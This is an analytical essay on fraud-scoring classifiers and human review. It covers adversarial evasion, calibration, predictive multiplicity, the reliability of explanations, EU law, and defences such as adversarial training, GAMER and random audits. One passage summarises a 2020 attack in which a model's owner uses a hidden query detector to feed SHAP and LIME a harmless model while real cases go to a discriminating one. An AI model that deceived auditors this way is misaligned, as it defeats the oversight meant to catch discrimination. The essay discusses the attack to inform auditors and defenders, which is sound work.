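The Allegheny result probably applies to technical faults in fraud scoring too, as long as reviewers see the original records and have time to read them. But in an attack, the fraudster alters the order itself, so the classifier and the reviewer both see the altered version. Some changes would hardly affect a person's judgement. A reviewer can assess an order reduced from $240 to $234 much as before, although the lower fraud score may still reassure them. Other changes, such as an email address that matches the cardholder's name, could mislead both the classifier and the reviewer.

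A fraudster can also repeat whatever works. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment would have caught about 67% of errors if the four kinds had been equally common, but 31% if an attacker had found out which kind people usually miss and used only that kind. Detection rates for random errors therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch an attack designed to get past them.

An attacker might also choose when to strike. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulate people whose trust in a system rises and falls with its performance, and find that well-timed attacks can do more damage than frequent ones. They attribute this to people checking less after a run of good advice, and ceasing to rely on the system after obvious errors. But in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which used real participants, people did about equally well whether the first three figures had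 all been right or all wrong.

No published experiment appears to have tested how fraud reviewers judge adversarially altered transactions. Research on adversarial examples seldom deals with people. Fan and colleagues screened a list of 9,275 papers in the field and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors.

A few studies have tested people on other adversarial material. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that images altered to fool a classifier also biased the judgements of people who saw them briefly. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), ten participants watched simulated control tasks and labelled conspicuous attacks as false more than 80% of the time. They labelled attacks designed to look consistent as false 32% of the time, about the same rate as for sequences with no attack. Both results suggest that people can miss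 deliberate changes, but judging an image or a moving pendulum is very different from reviewing an order.

*Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) describes a preregistered trial in which unsuspecting reviewers saw paper abstracts altered to manipulate the software that assigns papers to reviewers. A comparable test with fraud reviewers looks feasible. A fraud team could mix altered copies of past orders with ordinary ones and compare how often reviewers stop each kind.

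## How far can a reviewer trust a flag without an explanation?

A reviewer who opens a flagged order without an explanation knows that its score crossed a threshold, but not why. How much to rely on the flag depends on whether the order is fraudulent, whether the system would still flag it after a small change to the order or the model, and whether anyone knows why the system flagged it. The answers to these three questions can differ, as these invented orders show.

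| Order | Fraudulent? | Would the flag survive a small change? | Does anyone know why the system raised it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 headphones on a stolen card, scored by the three-tree model from the second section | Yes | No, taking $6 off the price removes it | Yes, every split is visible |
| Gift cards on a stolen card, scored far above the threshold by a neural network | Yes | Yes | No |
| A genuine customer's first order, for $900, caught by a rule against first orders above $500 | No | Yes | Yes |

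The last flag is stable and fully explained, but wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical data, draws the same distinction between whether a prediction is correct and whether an equally valid model could have made a different one. Models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for every record, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

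### How likely is a flagged order to be fraudulent?

At the merchant, about 15% of the orders in the review band were fraudulent, so a reviewer who knows only that an order is in the band should put the chance of fraud at about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

odds of fraud after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | fraud) / P(evidence | genuine)

If an order has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. Finding a clue that is four times as likely to appear in a fraudulent order as in a genuine one raises the odds to 0.706, a chance of about 41%. For example, suppose 1,000 orders are waiting for review, and the clue appears in 60 of the 150 frauds and 85 of the 850 genuine orders. Of the 145 orders with the clue, 60 are fraudulent, or 41%. Of the 855 without it, 90 are fraudulent, so a reviewer who looks for the clue and doesn't find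 it should lower the estimate to about 11%.

Under the merchant's cost estimates, declining an order is cheaper than approving it once the chance of fraud exceeds about 21%. If that chance starts at 15%, evidence 1.5 times as likely under fraud as under a legitimate order raises it to about that level. The reviewer's own findings can therefore decide the case even when they are far from conclusive, though this calculation ignores the option to escalate.

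However, the evidence must be something the classifier has not already used. Suppose a delivery address different from the billing address is ten times as common among frauds as among genuine orders overall. The classifier has probably used this already, and many genuine orders are in the review band because of it. If 60% of the frauds and 50% of the genuine orders in the band have such an address, seeing one raises the chance of fraud only from 15% to 17.5%. A reviewer who applied the factor of ten would estimate 64%.

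Two clues can also overlap. Two independent clues that are each four times as likely under fraud would together raise the chance of fraud to 74%. But if a new email address nearly always comes with a new account, seeing both adds little evidence beyond seeing one.

### Calibration and why it can fail under attack

The 15% is an average for the whole band, and an order that scores 610 is probably riskier than one that scores 510. A reviewer could use the score itself if it were calibrated, meaning that about 30% of orders that score 0.3 are fraudulent. A fraud team can check this by grouping past orders by score and comparing each group's average score with its actual fraud rate. It can then replace the raw scores with those rates.

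Weerts and colleagues warn that raw scores are often poorly calibrated and can mislead the people who process alerts. One cause is training that gives rare frauds extra weight. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) trained a graph neural network on the IEEE-CIS transactions and gave each fraud about 27.6 times the weight of a genuine payment. The model best balanced precision and recall at a threshold of 0.86. If the weighting multiplied the predicted odds of fraud by 27.6 and the model were otherwise accurate, a transaction with a score of 0.86 would have only about an 18% chance of being fraudulent.

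An attack can break calibration even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives 1,000 orders a score of 0.10, of which 100 are fraudulent, and 200 orders a score of 0.60, of which 120 are. Fraudsters then alter 100 of the frauds in the higher group so that they score 0.10. The fraud rate rises to 18% in the lower group and falls to 20% in the higher group, so the two scores now indicate almost the same risk. Recalibration would correct this once the bank had reliable labels, but the attackers may have changed their methods by then.

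Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of a probability. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated bank transfers. At the paper's main setting, a transfer keeps the label "illicit" unless it scores lower than about 90% of known illicit transfers, and keeps the label "normal" unless it scores higher than about 90% of known normal ones. Transfers that keep both labels go to a person.

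The 90% guarantee applies to each class separately and is not the chance that a label is right. Of the roughly 1.24 million transfers in the test data, 2,094 were illicit. The guarantee allows the method to rule out "normal" for up to a tenth of the normal transfers, or about 124,000, so a transfer left with only the label "illicit" could still be much more likely to be normal. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, which an attacker tries to prevent.

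### Does evasion weaken approvals more than flags?

Fraudsters try to evade the classifier to avoid a flag, so an order may have been approved because evasion succeeded. If an order was flagged, any such attempt failed. The risk of evasion is therefore a reason to doubt an approval, but not to doubt that a particular flagged order is fraudulent.

However, when frauds evade detection, a smaller share of the flags are fraudulent. Out of a million payments, the first section's hypothetical classifier flagged 510 frauds and 5,000 legitimate payments, and approved 170 frauds. If 200 of the 510 flagged frauds had evaded it, the fraud rate would fall from 9.3% to 5.8% among flags and rise from 0.017% to 0.037% among approvals. The change among flags is far larger in percentage points, but the odds of fraud change more among approvals, rising by a factor of 2.2 compared with a fall by a factor of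 1.6 among flags.

More generally, suppose that a classifier originally catches c frauds and misses m, and that e of the caught frauds then evade it. The odds among approvals are multiplied by (m + e)/m, and those among flags are divided by c/(c − e). The first factor is larger when

e < c − m

In the example, the odds of fraud therefore change more among approvals than among flags until 340 frauds evade the classifier. Beyond that, the flags lose more of their value.

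*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* reports a network-traffic attack that more than halved XGBoost's recall without changing its false positive rate. The attack reduced the odds that a flagged record was malicious by a factor of about 2.2, but raised the odds for an unflagged record several hundredfold. The second change was much larger because the classifier had missed almost no malicious records before the attack.

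With two thresholds, an attack can make a review flag stronger evidence of fraud. In the fourth section's invented example, altered orders moved both into and out of review, and the number of frauds under review rose from 300 to 380. If 1,700 genuine orders were also under review, the fraud rate in the queue would rise from 15% to 18%.

The asymmetry depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to overload reviewers or get them used to approving flagged orders would try to cause false alarms. If the attacker added 500 harmless orders designed to look suspicious to a queue of 1,000 flagged orders, the share of fraud would fall from 15% to 10%. A clue four times as likely to appear in a fraudulent order as in a legitimate one would then raise the chance of fraud only to 31%. A sudden rise in similar flags is therefore a reason to trust each of them less, at least until the team knows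 the cause.

Ordinary noise is a more common reason to doubt a flag. It affects flags as well as approvals, and it may affect flags more because low scores are much more common than high ones. Suppose 5,000 orders score just below a threshold and 2,000 just above it. If noise moves a tenth of each group across, 500 orders gain a flag and 200 lose one, and most of the new flags are on genuine orders. In the PixSim simulation, random noise also filled the queue with the wrong cases. A flag close to the threshold therefore deserves less weight than one far above it, whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

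### How to test a single flag

A fraud team can rescore the order after making small changes that should not alter the right decision. It might vary the amount by a few dollars, write the same address differently or shift the time by a few minutes. It should not replace a stranger's delivery address with the cardholder's, since that would be good evidence that the order is genuine. Related fields have to change together so that every version could be a real order.

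For the headphones order, the team could try every whole-dollar amount from $230 to $250. The three-tree model flags 16 of the 21 versions and approves the five below $235. Varying the account's age from 7 to 17 days does not change the result. The flag is unstable because the model has a price split just below the actual price.

Testing randomly changed versions of a transaction gives only a rough estimate of how often such changes would remove its flag. If 100 versions all keep the flag, about 3% of all such versions could still lose it. An attacker could find one of those exceptions by searching deliberately, so the result is evidence that the flag is robust to random changes but doesn't rule out a successful attack.

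The team can also retrain the model and see whether the new versions flag the same order. Models with similar overall accuracy can make different predictions for the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Such models are easy to produce. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes 100 XGBoost models of credit-card default that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On a standard measure of how well a model separates customers who default from those who don't, their scores ranged only from 41.3% to 43.6%.

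Two classifiers with similar accuracy can flag very different payments. If each catches 510 of 680 frauds and wrongly flags 5,000 of 999,320 legitimate payments, they must share at least 340 flagged frauds but need not share any false alarms. They could agree on all 5,510 flags or on only 6% of them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of predictions about reoffending, cautions that disagreement may be far milder than this worst case suggests, because models' predictions can overlap heavily.

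Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend using a "conflict ratio" to measure how far comparably accurate models disagree about each person. This only requires retraining, for example with different settings or slightly different data. They argue that the organisation using a system should receive this information so that it can judge whether the output for a given person is reliable enough.

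Suppose 14 of 20 retrained models flag the headphones order. In a much larger set of such models, the share that flag it could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Even if all 20 flagged it, up to about one in seven of the larger set might not. The team should also set each model's threshold to produce the same number of alerts. Otherwise, differences in how the models scale their scores will look like disagreement about the order.

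*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines the two tests. A case goes to a person if the average prediction of several models is close to the threshold or if the individual models' predictions vary under small changes. Compared with checking a single model, this substantially reduced the number of wrong predictions that went unreviewed and moderately increased the number of cases sent to a person.

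They tested language models, including some that classified records from tables, and made the small changes to a model's internal representation of the input. A fraud team would need changes that correspond to real orders. Their calculation also assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer, but the merchant's reviewers missed at least half of the frauds.

### Why an unstable flag is not necessarily false

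Orders that score just above and just below the threshold have about the same risk of fraud. If scores are well calibrated, an order that scores 0.20 has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, and the system flags it because the threshold is 0.192. A trivial change that lowers the score to 0.19 removes the flag, but it lowers the estimated chance of fraud by only one percentage point. An unstable flag therefore shows that the score was close to the threshold, not that the order is genuine.

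If a business sets its threshold where approving and declining an order cost the same on average, a wrong choice near that threshold tends to cost little on average. For a $240 order with a 22% chance of fraud, approving costs about $158 on average and declining costs about $150. Approving such orders instead of declining them therefore costs only about $8 or $9 more per order on average, although a single mistake may cost much more.

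A large jump in the score is a different problem. Taking $6 off the headphones order lowers its score from 0.289 to 0.148. Such a small discount can hardly halve the risk, so at least one of the scores must be a poor estimate. The average over the 21 versions, 0.26, is less sensitive to the position of the split and is still above the threshold. The instability is a good reason to distrust the exact score, but it doesn't justify approving the order.

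A flag that a small change to the transaction would remove can be weak evidence of fraud. An attacker who uses an imperfect substitute model to aim for a score just below the threshold will sometimes get one just above it. In Cartella and colleagues' production test, most of the altered frauds got a lower score, but few got one low enough to avoid review.

As Banerjee and colleagues put it, consistency does not imply correctness. A flag can persist across retrained models and still be wrong, because those models usually learn from the same data and can share its errors. If the bank recorded genuine orders from one region as fraud, every new version of the model might flag the next genuine order from there.

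### Would an explanation settle the matter?

An explanation might answer the third question, why the system raised the flag, if it were reliable. In the experiments with reviewers, explanations made them more confident without measurably improving their decisions, so there is little evidence that an explanation would help with the first question.

In the tests by Jesus and colleagues, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared on average 53.0% of the six fields each listed, or about three. LIME shared 41.0% with SHAP and 23.5% with TreeInterpreter. Two lists drawn at random from the 111 available fields would share about 5%, so the methods were clearly picking up something in common. Even so, different methods would give a reviewer noticeably different explanations of the same order.

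Half of the orders in those tests were fraudulent, and LIME named the same field in 89.7% of cases. That field can therefore have appeared at most about 1.26 times as often in explanations of frauds as in explanations of genuine orders. By Bayes' rule, seeing it could raise a 15% chance of fraud to no more than about 18%. The field's presence in the list is therefore almost no evidence of fraud, though the size and direction of its contribution might be more informative.

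An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what affected the model's score. Researchers often test this by removing the fields ranked highest in the explanation and measuring how much worse the model performs. Uddin and Aziz ran this test on the IEEE-CIS transactions, measuring performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment. Removing XGBoost's five highest-ranked fields lowered its AUC by 0.19, and removing 15 lowered it by 0.29, so these fields mattered to the model.

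The reverse test, which keeps only the listed fields, is less convincing. For an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, Uddin and Aziz describe a result of 0.495 as close to chance. XGBoost's result was 0.500, yet they consider its explanations highly faithful. Another of the LSTM's results is slightly negative, which is impossible for an AUC, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

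Shahbazi and colleagues compared the transfers picked out by explanations with the laundering patterns built into their simulated data. The overlap, meaning the number of transfers in both lists divided by the number in either, averaged 21.4%, compared with 1.0% for a random choice. At 21.4%, roughly a third of each list matched. The researchers tested only five transfers per pattern. A low overlap doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have detected the transfer by a clue outside the pattern, which a faithful explanation would report.

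Some explanations change even when the model and the case stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom a neural network rejected with high confidence. One run of SHAP emphasised the amount of credit and her existing credit lines, while another emphasised her savings, checking account and credit history. The method estimated Shapley values from random samples, so chance affected the result. TreeSHAP avoids this source of variation by calculating the values exactly for tree-based models.

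Retraining can change explanations too. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five most important fields in models trained with different random seeds. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the average overlap was 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a neural network. Different types of model had an average overlap of 0.44, or about three shared fields out of five, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

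In Uddin and Aziz's study, the field rankings were also much more stable for XGBoost than for the LSTM. Across 30 small samples of test transactions, the rankings scored 0.99 for XGBoost and 0.50 for the LSTM, where 1 means perfect agreement. But both this study and the freight study ranked fields by importance over many records, and a stable overall ranking does not guarantee a stable explanation of one flagged payment.

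Explanations that focus on a few fields can also be less stable. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the version of Shapley values most concentrated on a few fields was also the most sensitive to small changes in the input. Participants rated it as confusing.

The owner of a model can make explanations deliberately misleading. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews a 2020 attack on LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a model by querying it with artificial records. A hidden detector recognises these queries and sends them to a harmless model, but sends real cases to one that discriminates. Both methods gave reassuring explanations, and the deception reduced accuracy very little.

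*Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated this kind of test with a model that depended on race. SHAP ranked an irrelevant decoy field first in 87.0% of explanations and race first in 4.0%. The paper's proposed method ranked race first in 90.5% and never ranked the decoy in the top three.

These attacks require control of the model, which a fraudster normally lacks, so they matter more to an auditor or a bank that buys a fraud classifier from a vendor. The survey also describes a proof that such deception can remain possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

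### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A classifier that only screens payments for fraud is therefore normally not high-risk under this item. The exception would not cover also using the same model to assess whether someone should get a loan.

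For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and Article 13 requires instructions that cover, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific people or groups. Frohnapfel and colleagues see these duties, and the Article 11 duty on technical documentation, as a reason to report predictive multiplicity for individuals. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

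Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation has no general exception for fraud detection, but it allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring as something the law may authorise. When a business relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

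It is debatable whether declining one $240 order is significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the case is much stronger for blocking a bank account. A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person reviews it. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A fraud score that reviewers almost always follow might raise the same issue.

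Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

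## What makes the classifier and the review process more robust?

A fraud team can train its classifier to resist altered transactions, or make it rely less on fields that are easy to fake. It can also check a random sample of approved orders, assign cases to reviewers more carefully, or add a second automated assessment. Researchers have tested the classifier changes against attacks. The studies of case assignment and second automated assessments included neither an attacker nor human reviewers, so the evidence for those measures is much weaker.

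### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered frauds, still labelled as fraud, to the training data. For the headphones order and the three-tree model of the second section, it would go like this:

1. The team trains a classifier in the ordinary way. It flags the order at $240 but approves it at $234.
2. A program takes frauds from the training data and searches for the permitted change that lowers each score the most. For this order, it finds the $6 discount.
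3. The team adds the $234 version to the data with the label "fraud" and trains the classifier further.
4. The program attacks the updated classifier, because closing one gap may leave or open another.
5. The team repeats the cycle until the results stop improving on a separate set of freshly attacked frauds.

Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters W to minimise the average error L on the records as they are. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst permitted version of each record:

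min over W of the average of [ max over p in P(x) of L(s(x + p), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and P(x) is the set of permitted changes to record x. If P(x) leaves out changes that fraudsters can make, the classifier stays vulnerable to those changes. If it includes changes that nobody could make, the classifier may be less accurate because it is built to resist attacks that will never happen.

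In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues applied adversarial training to their neural network. The table shows the network's PR-AUC, averaged over three runs. The attacks changed only mutable fields and produced only feasible records, except on the European card data, where the fields are anonymous and these rules can't be applied.

| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
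|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The result is clearest on Lending Club, where the attack cut the network's PR-AUC by two-thirds and adversarial training restored all of it. On IEEE-CIS, the attack lowered the undefended network's PR-AUC by only 0.021, but adversarial training raised PR-AUC under attack by 0.041, so the trained network did better under attack than the undefended one did without an attack. Resistance to the attack can't explain all of that gain. Training on altered records may have improved the classifier in general, or the difference may be partly chance, since standard deviations across the runs on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were 0.02 to 0.05. Adversarial training brought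 no gain on the European cards.

Zeng and colleagues don't report how the adversarially trained networks performed on unaltered records, so we don't know whether the training reduced accuracy on those records. They also used the same attack method and the same limit on changes for training and testing, so the results show that the networks learned to resist that attack but provide little evidence that they would resist others.

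Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the mean back to that limit. It made no difference on Lending Club and lowered the PR-AUC on the other datasets. An attack that moves each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation rarely pushes a value past the limit, so clipping undoes little of the attack. It may also remove evidence, since an extreme value can be a sign of fraud.

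The ensemble is a different model rather than a defence added to the neural network. It had the highest average on the card data, where the test contained only about ten frauds. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030, slightly less than a random ranking would. Combining several models therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, but the reason for the low score is uncertain. The attack needs gradients, but the ensemble includes XGBoost, which has none, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this.

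### Carrying changes through to derived fields

Standard adversarial training edits the finished record directly, including derived fields such as totals and averages, so the classifier may learn from records that could never occur. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, instead change the raw fields and then update the derived ones.

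Some updates can be calculated exactly. If a card's payments in the past hour add up to 1,200 and the fraudster lowers the current one from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. If the fraudster switches to a new card, the count of recent payments becomes one.

Changing a payment's time is harder to carry through to the derived fields, because it changes which other payments fall in each time window. Recalculating every window during training would take too long, so the program estimates the new values. For a busy shop's monthly count, it looks up the average at the new time. For a card with few payments, it uses a regression model trained to predict how a delay changes the counts and totals. The researchers dropped the derived fields they could not estimate well, which did not significantly reduce ordinary performance.

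They also interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, on a scale where making every change at once costs 100. Changing the network details costs 3, the location 4, the time up to 18 and the amount up to 26. A new card number costs 33, and a completely different card 49. With a budget of 30, an attacker can change the amount and the location but not the card.

Melo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, tested this on about 34 million real online card payments. They trained on the first ten weeks, tuned on the next four and tested on the last six. The undefended classifier caught 58% of frauds when it flagged 1% of legitimate payments. Its average recall over false positive rates from 0% to 1%, their main measure, was 42%.

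Moderately strong attacks reduced the undefended classifier's performance by about 30%, and the strongest left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training largely prevented these losses, but it lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. With an average recall of 42%, a relative drop of that size means the classifier misses about two or three more frauds in every hundred.

Training against stronger attacks did not always help. A classifier trained only against cheap changes resisted them better than one also trained against card switches. A team that can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms therefore has to decide which attacks it most expects.

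This is better evidence for payment firms than FraudBench because it comes from a large set of real payments and a type of model that these firms commonly use. But the costs are rough judgements, which the researchers call illustrative. The simulated attacker could also see the classifier's scores, and it used similar searches in training and testing.

### Robust training of tree ensembles

Melo and colleagues tested a gradient-boosting ensemble. Its score has no useful gradient, so their program searched for attacks by trial and error. It tried a range of values for every permitted field, kept the single change that lowered the score most, and repeated this until no change lowered the score further or the budget ran out. The researchers then updated the ensemble with further rounds of boosting on the altered frauds. They altered only 5% of the training frauds because larger shares gave faster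 progress but similar final robustness, and harmed performance on unaltered payments more.

Another approach changes how each tree chooses its splits. An ordinary tree picks the split that best separates frauds from genuine orders in the data. A robust tree picks the one that separates them best after fraudsters have made their most damaging permitted changes. In this invented example, the training data hold 100 frauds and 100 genuine orders, and a fraudster can take up to $10 off the price:

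| Split | Genuine orders on the risky side | Frauds on the risky side | Frauds left there after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of at least $235 | 10 | 80 | 30 |
| Account newer than 30 days | 10 | 70 | 70 |

With ordinary training, the tree splits on the transaction amount; with robust training, it splits on the account's age. The robust tree catches ten fewer frauds than the ordinary one when no fraudsters adapt, but 40 more when they all do. Which tree is better in practice depends on how many fraudsters actually adapt, which can't be measured by testing on altered records alone.

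### Relying less on fields that are cheap to fake

An account's age is hard to fake, but fraudsters can buy older accounts. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a paper by Tan, Zhao and colleagues presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, reports that a six-month-old account can be bought for about $42, compared with about $21 for a new one. The paper's method, GAMER, uses such costs to set how often a classifier relies on each field.

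It treats each field as a game between the fraudster and the detection system. Falsifying the field costs the fraudster C. It brings in an extra ΔU on average if the system uses the field, and nothing if the system ignores it. If the system uses the field with probability p, falsifying it yields pΔU − C. The system sets p so that this is zero, or always uses the field if faking it costs more than it brings in:

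p = min(1, C / ΔU)

In the paper's example, a successful fraud is worth $50. Falsifying one field costs $4 and raises the chance of success from 20.71% to 37.59% if the system uses the field. The extra gain is 50 × 0.1688, or $8.44, so the system should use the field 4/8.44 of the time, about 47%. (The paper gives 45%, which doesn't match its own formula.)

GAMER combines two models. One uses all the fields, and the other uses a random selection drawn with these probabilities. The two scores are usually close for an ordinary payment. If they differ by more than they did for, say, 95% of the training payments, the system treats the payment as falsified and uses the decision of the model with the random selection. However, if the model with all the fields classifies the payment as fraud, that decision stands.

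The second model can therefore add flags but never remove them, so any loss of accuracy on unaltered payments must come from extra false alarms, and there could be many. With the 95% limit, about 50,000 of a million ordinary payments would go to the second model. If it flagged a tenth of them, it would add 5,000 flags, nearly doubling the 5,510 in the first section's example.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on IEEE-CIS with attacks that could change every field and ignored the attacker's costs. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. TRADES did best of the four forms of adversarial training they compared.

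| Training | F1 without an attack | F1 under AutoAttack | F1 under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.830 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 0.592 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| GAMER | 0.801 | 0.636 | 0.731 |

GAMER lost about 3% of its F1 on unaltered payments, while TRADES lost 29%. Melo and colleagues' adversarial training reduced performance far less, though on a different measure. One likely reason TRADES lost more is that it prepared the classifier for small changes to all fields at once, including fields that no fraudster controls. Training with GAMER took about 10% longer than ordinary training in one test, whereas TRADES took about eight times as long.

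The costs fed into the game have only a modest effect on F1. Distorting them by up to 300% lowered F1 by only 6.5% on average. On the European card data, setting the probabilities by cost improved F1 by at most 1.7% over using every field half the time, although it reduced the attacks' success rate by up to a third. Much of the protection may therefore come from the randomness itself.

Randomness has drawbacks. If the system draws new fields for each payment, it can flag an order on one attempt and approve the same order on the next, so the score becomes less stable as it becomes more robust. An auditor could reproduce a decision only if the system had recorded which fields it drew. A fraudster might also resubmit the order in the hope of a better draw, or average many responses to find changes that usually work. Tan and colleagues don't describe such attacks.

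### A test on falsified payments from a real attack

Tan and colleagues also had data that other researchers lacked on payments that real fraudsters had falsified. Several of the paper's co-authors work at Ant Group, and the data came from a large online payment company that the paper doesn't name. From 1 January 2023, fraudsters exploited flaws in the company's detection system, and its loss rate doubled that month. The researchers trained models on payments between businesses from October and November 2022, and tested them on payments from December 2022 and January 2023.

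The company's experts sorted 302 fields by how hard they were to falsify, and the system used them with probabilities of 0.65, 0.85 and 0.9. GAMER raised F1 by about 24%, from 0.534 to 0.666 with a gradient-boosting model and from 0.550 to 0.683 with a neural network. The 67.5% gain given in the paper's summary is apparently an average over daily results, so days when the ordinary model did very badly can dominate it.

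The test data were probably far more balanced than real payments. One of the adversarially trained networks had an AUC of 0.554, hardly better than guessing, yet an F1 of 0.516. That combination is very unlikely when customers complain about only 200 to 300 of 110,000 payments a day. The researchers trained on one fraud for every two legitimate payments, and in a sample with that ratio, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.5. The improvement may be real, but the published F1 doesn't show how many false alarms the company's staff would have to handle.

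The paper adds that deploying GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20%, and that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain the drop. Regulatory data suggested that attackers had moved to other payment platforms. Driving fraudsters elsewhere is worth paying for, but customers as a whole gain less than the company does.

### Estimating missed fraud with random audits

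A random audit can estimate how much fraud a business is currently approving, which none of these methods can do. The team picks approved orders at random, whatever their score, and investigates them thoroughly. If 1,000 audits find 3 frauds, the estimated fraud rate among approvals is 0.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 0.87%. For a million approved orders, that interval is about 600 to 8,700 missed frauds.

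An audit of this size would also be slow to reveal an attack. If missed fraud doubled and the next 1,000 audits found 6 frauds, the interval would be 0.2% to 1.3%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one.

Measuring rarer fraud requires far larger samples. In the first section's example, 170 of the 994,490 payments the classifier approved were fraudulent, or 0.017%. An audit of 1,000 approved payments would find no fraud 84% of the time, and that result would still be compatible with a fraud rate of 0.3%. The team would need to audit about 290,000 payments to find 50 frauds, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%.

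The team can get more from each audit by checking more orders near the threshold and weighting the results. Suppose that 100,000 approved orders score close to the threshold and 900,000 score lower. If 800 audits of the first group find 8 frauds and 200 audits of the second find none, the estimate is

100,000 × 8/800 + 900,000 × 0/200 = 1,000 frauds

However, finding no fraud in 200 audited low-scoring transactions is compatible with a fraud rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean more than 13,000 frauds among the low scores. An attacker with a good substitute model could design frauds that receive low scores. A team that worries about evasion should therefore keep auditing low-scoring transactions, even though most audits will find nothing.

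Reviewers' ordinary decisions are not accurate enough for an audit. With transaction data only, the merchant's reviewers stopped 48.6% of frauds and declined 18.7% of legitimate orders. At those rates, an audit of 1,000 orders with 3 frauds would produce one or two correct declines and about 186 wrong ones. Reviewers would probably decline fewer low-risk orders, but even a 1% error rate would mislabel about ten legitimate orders as fraud. The team has to confirm suspected fraud with the customer or wait for complaints. It should also contact some customers whose orders seem legitimate, or it will miss the frauds that look normal.

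At the merchant's 79 seconds per order, a first look at 1,000 orders takes about 22 hours. Researching each order for ten minutes takes 167 hours. If the team finds all three frauds before the goods leave, it avoids losses of $2,160 on orders like the headphones, or about $13 per hour of research. Audits are therefore a poor way to catch fraud. They are useful mainly for measurement, but they also supply correct labels for retraining on frauds that the classifier missed.

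### Assigning each case to the right reviewer

Once a case is in the queue, someone has to review it, and reviewers differ in what they get wrong. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate who is most likely to decide a case correctly and assign it to the classifier or to a particular person. For each case and reviewer, the system estimates the expected cost of an error:

expected cost = λ × P(wrong decline) + P(missed fraud)

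where λ is the cost of a wrong decline relative to a missed fraud. It then looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost that gives no reviewer more cases than they can handle.

The limit on workload makes this more than a matter of picking the best person for each case. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each take one more order:

| Order | Expected cost with Ana | Expected cost with Ben |
|---|---|---|
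| Headphones | $10 | $12 |
| Gift cards | $5 | $30 |

If the system assigns the headphones first, it gives them to Ana and leaves the gift cards to Ben, for an expected cost of $40. Giving the gift cards to Ana and the headphones to Ben would have an expected cost of $17.

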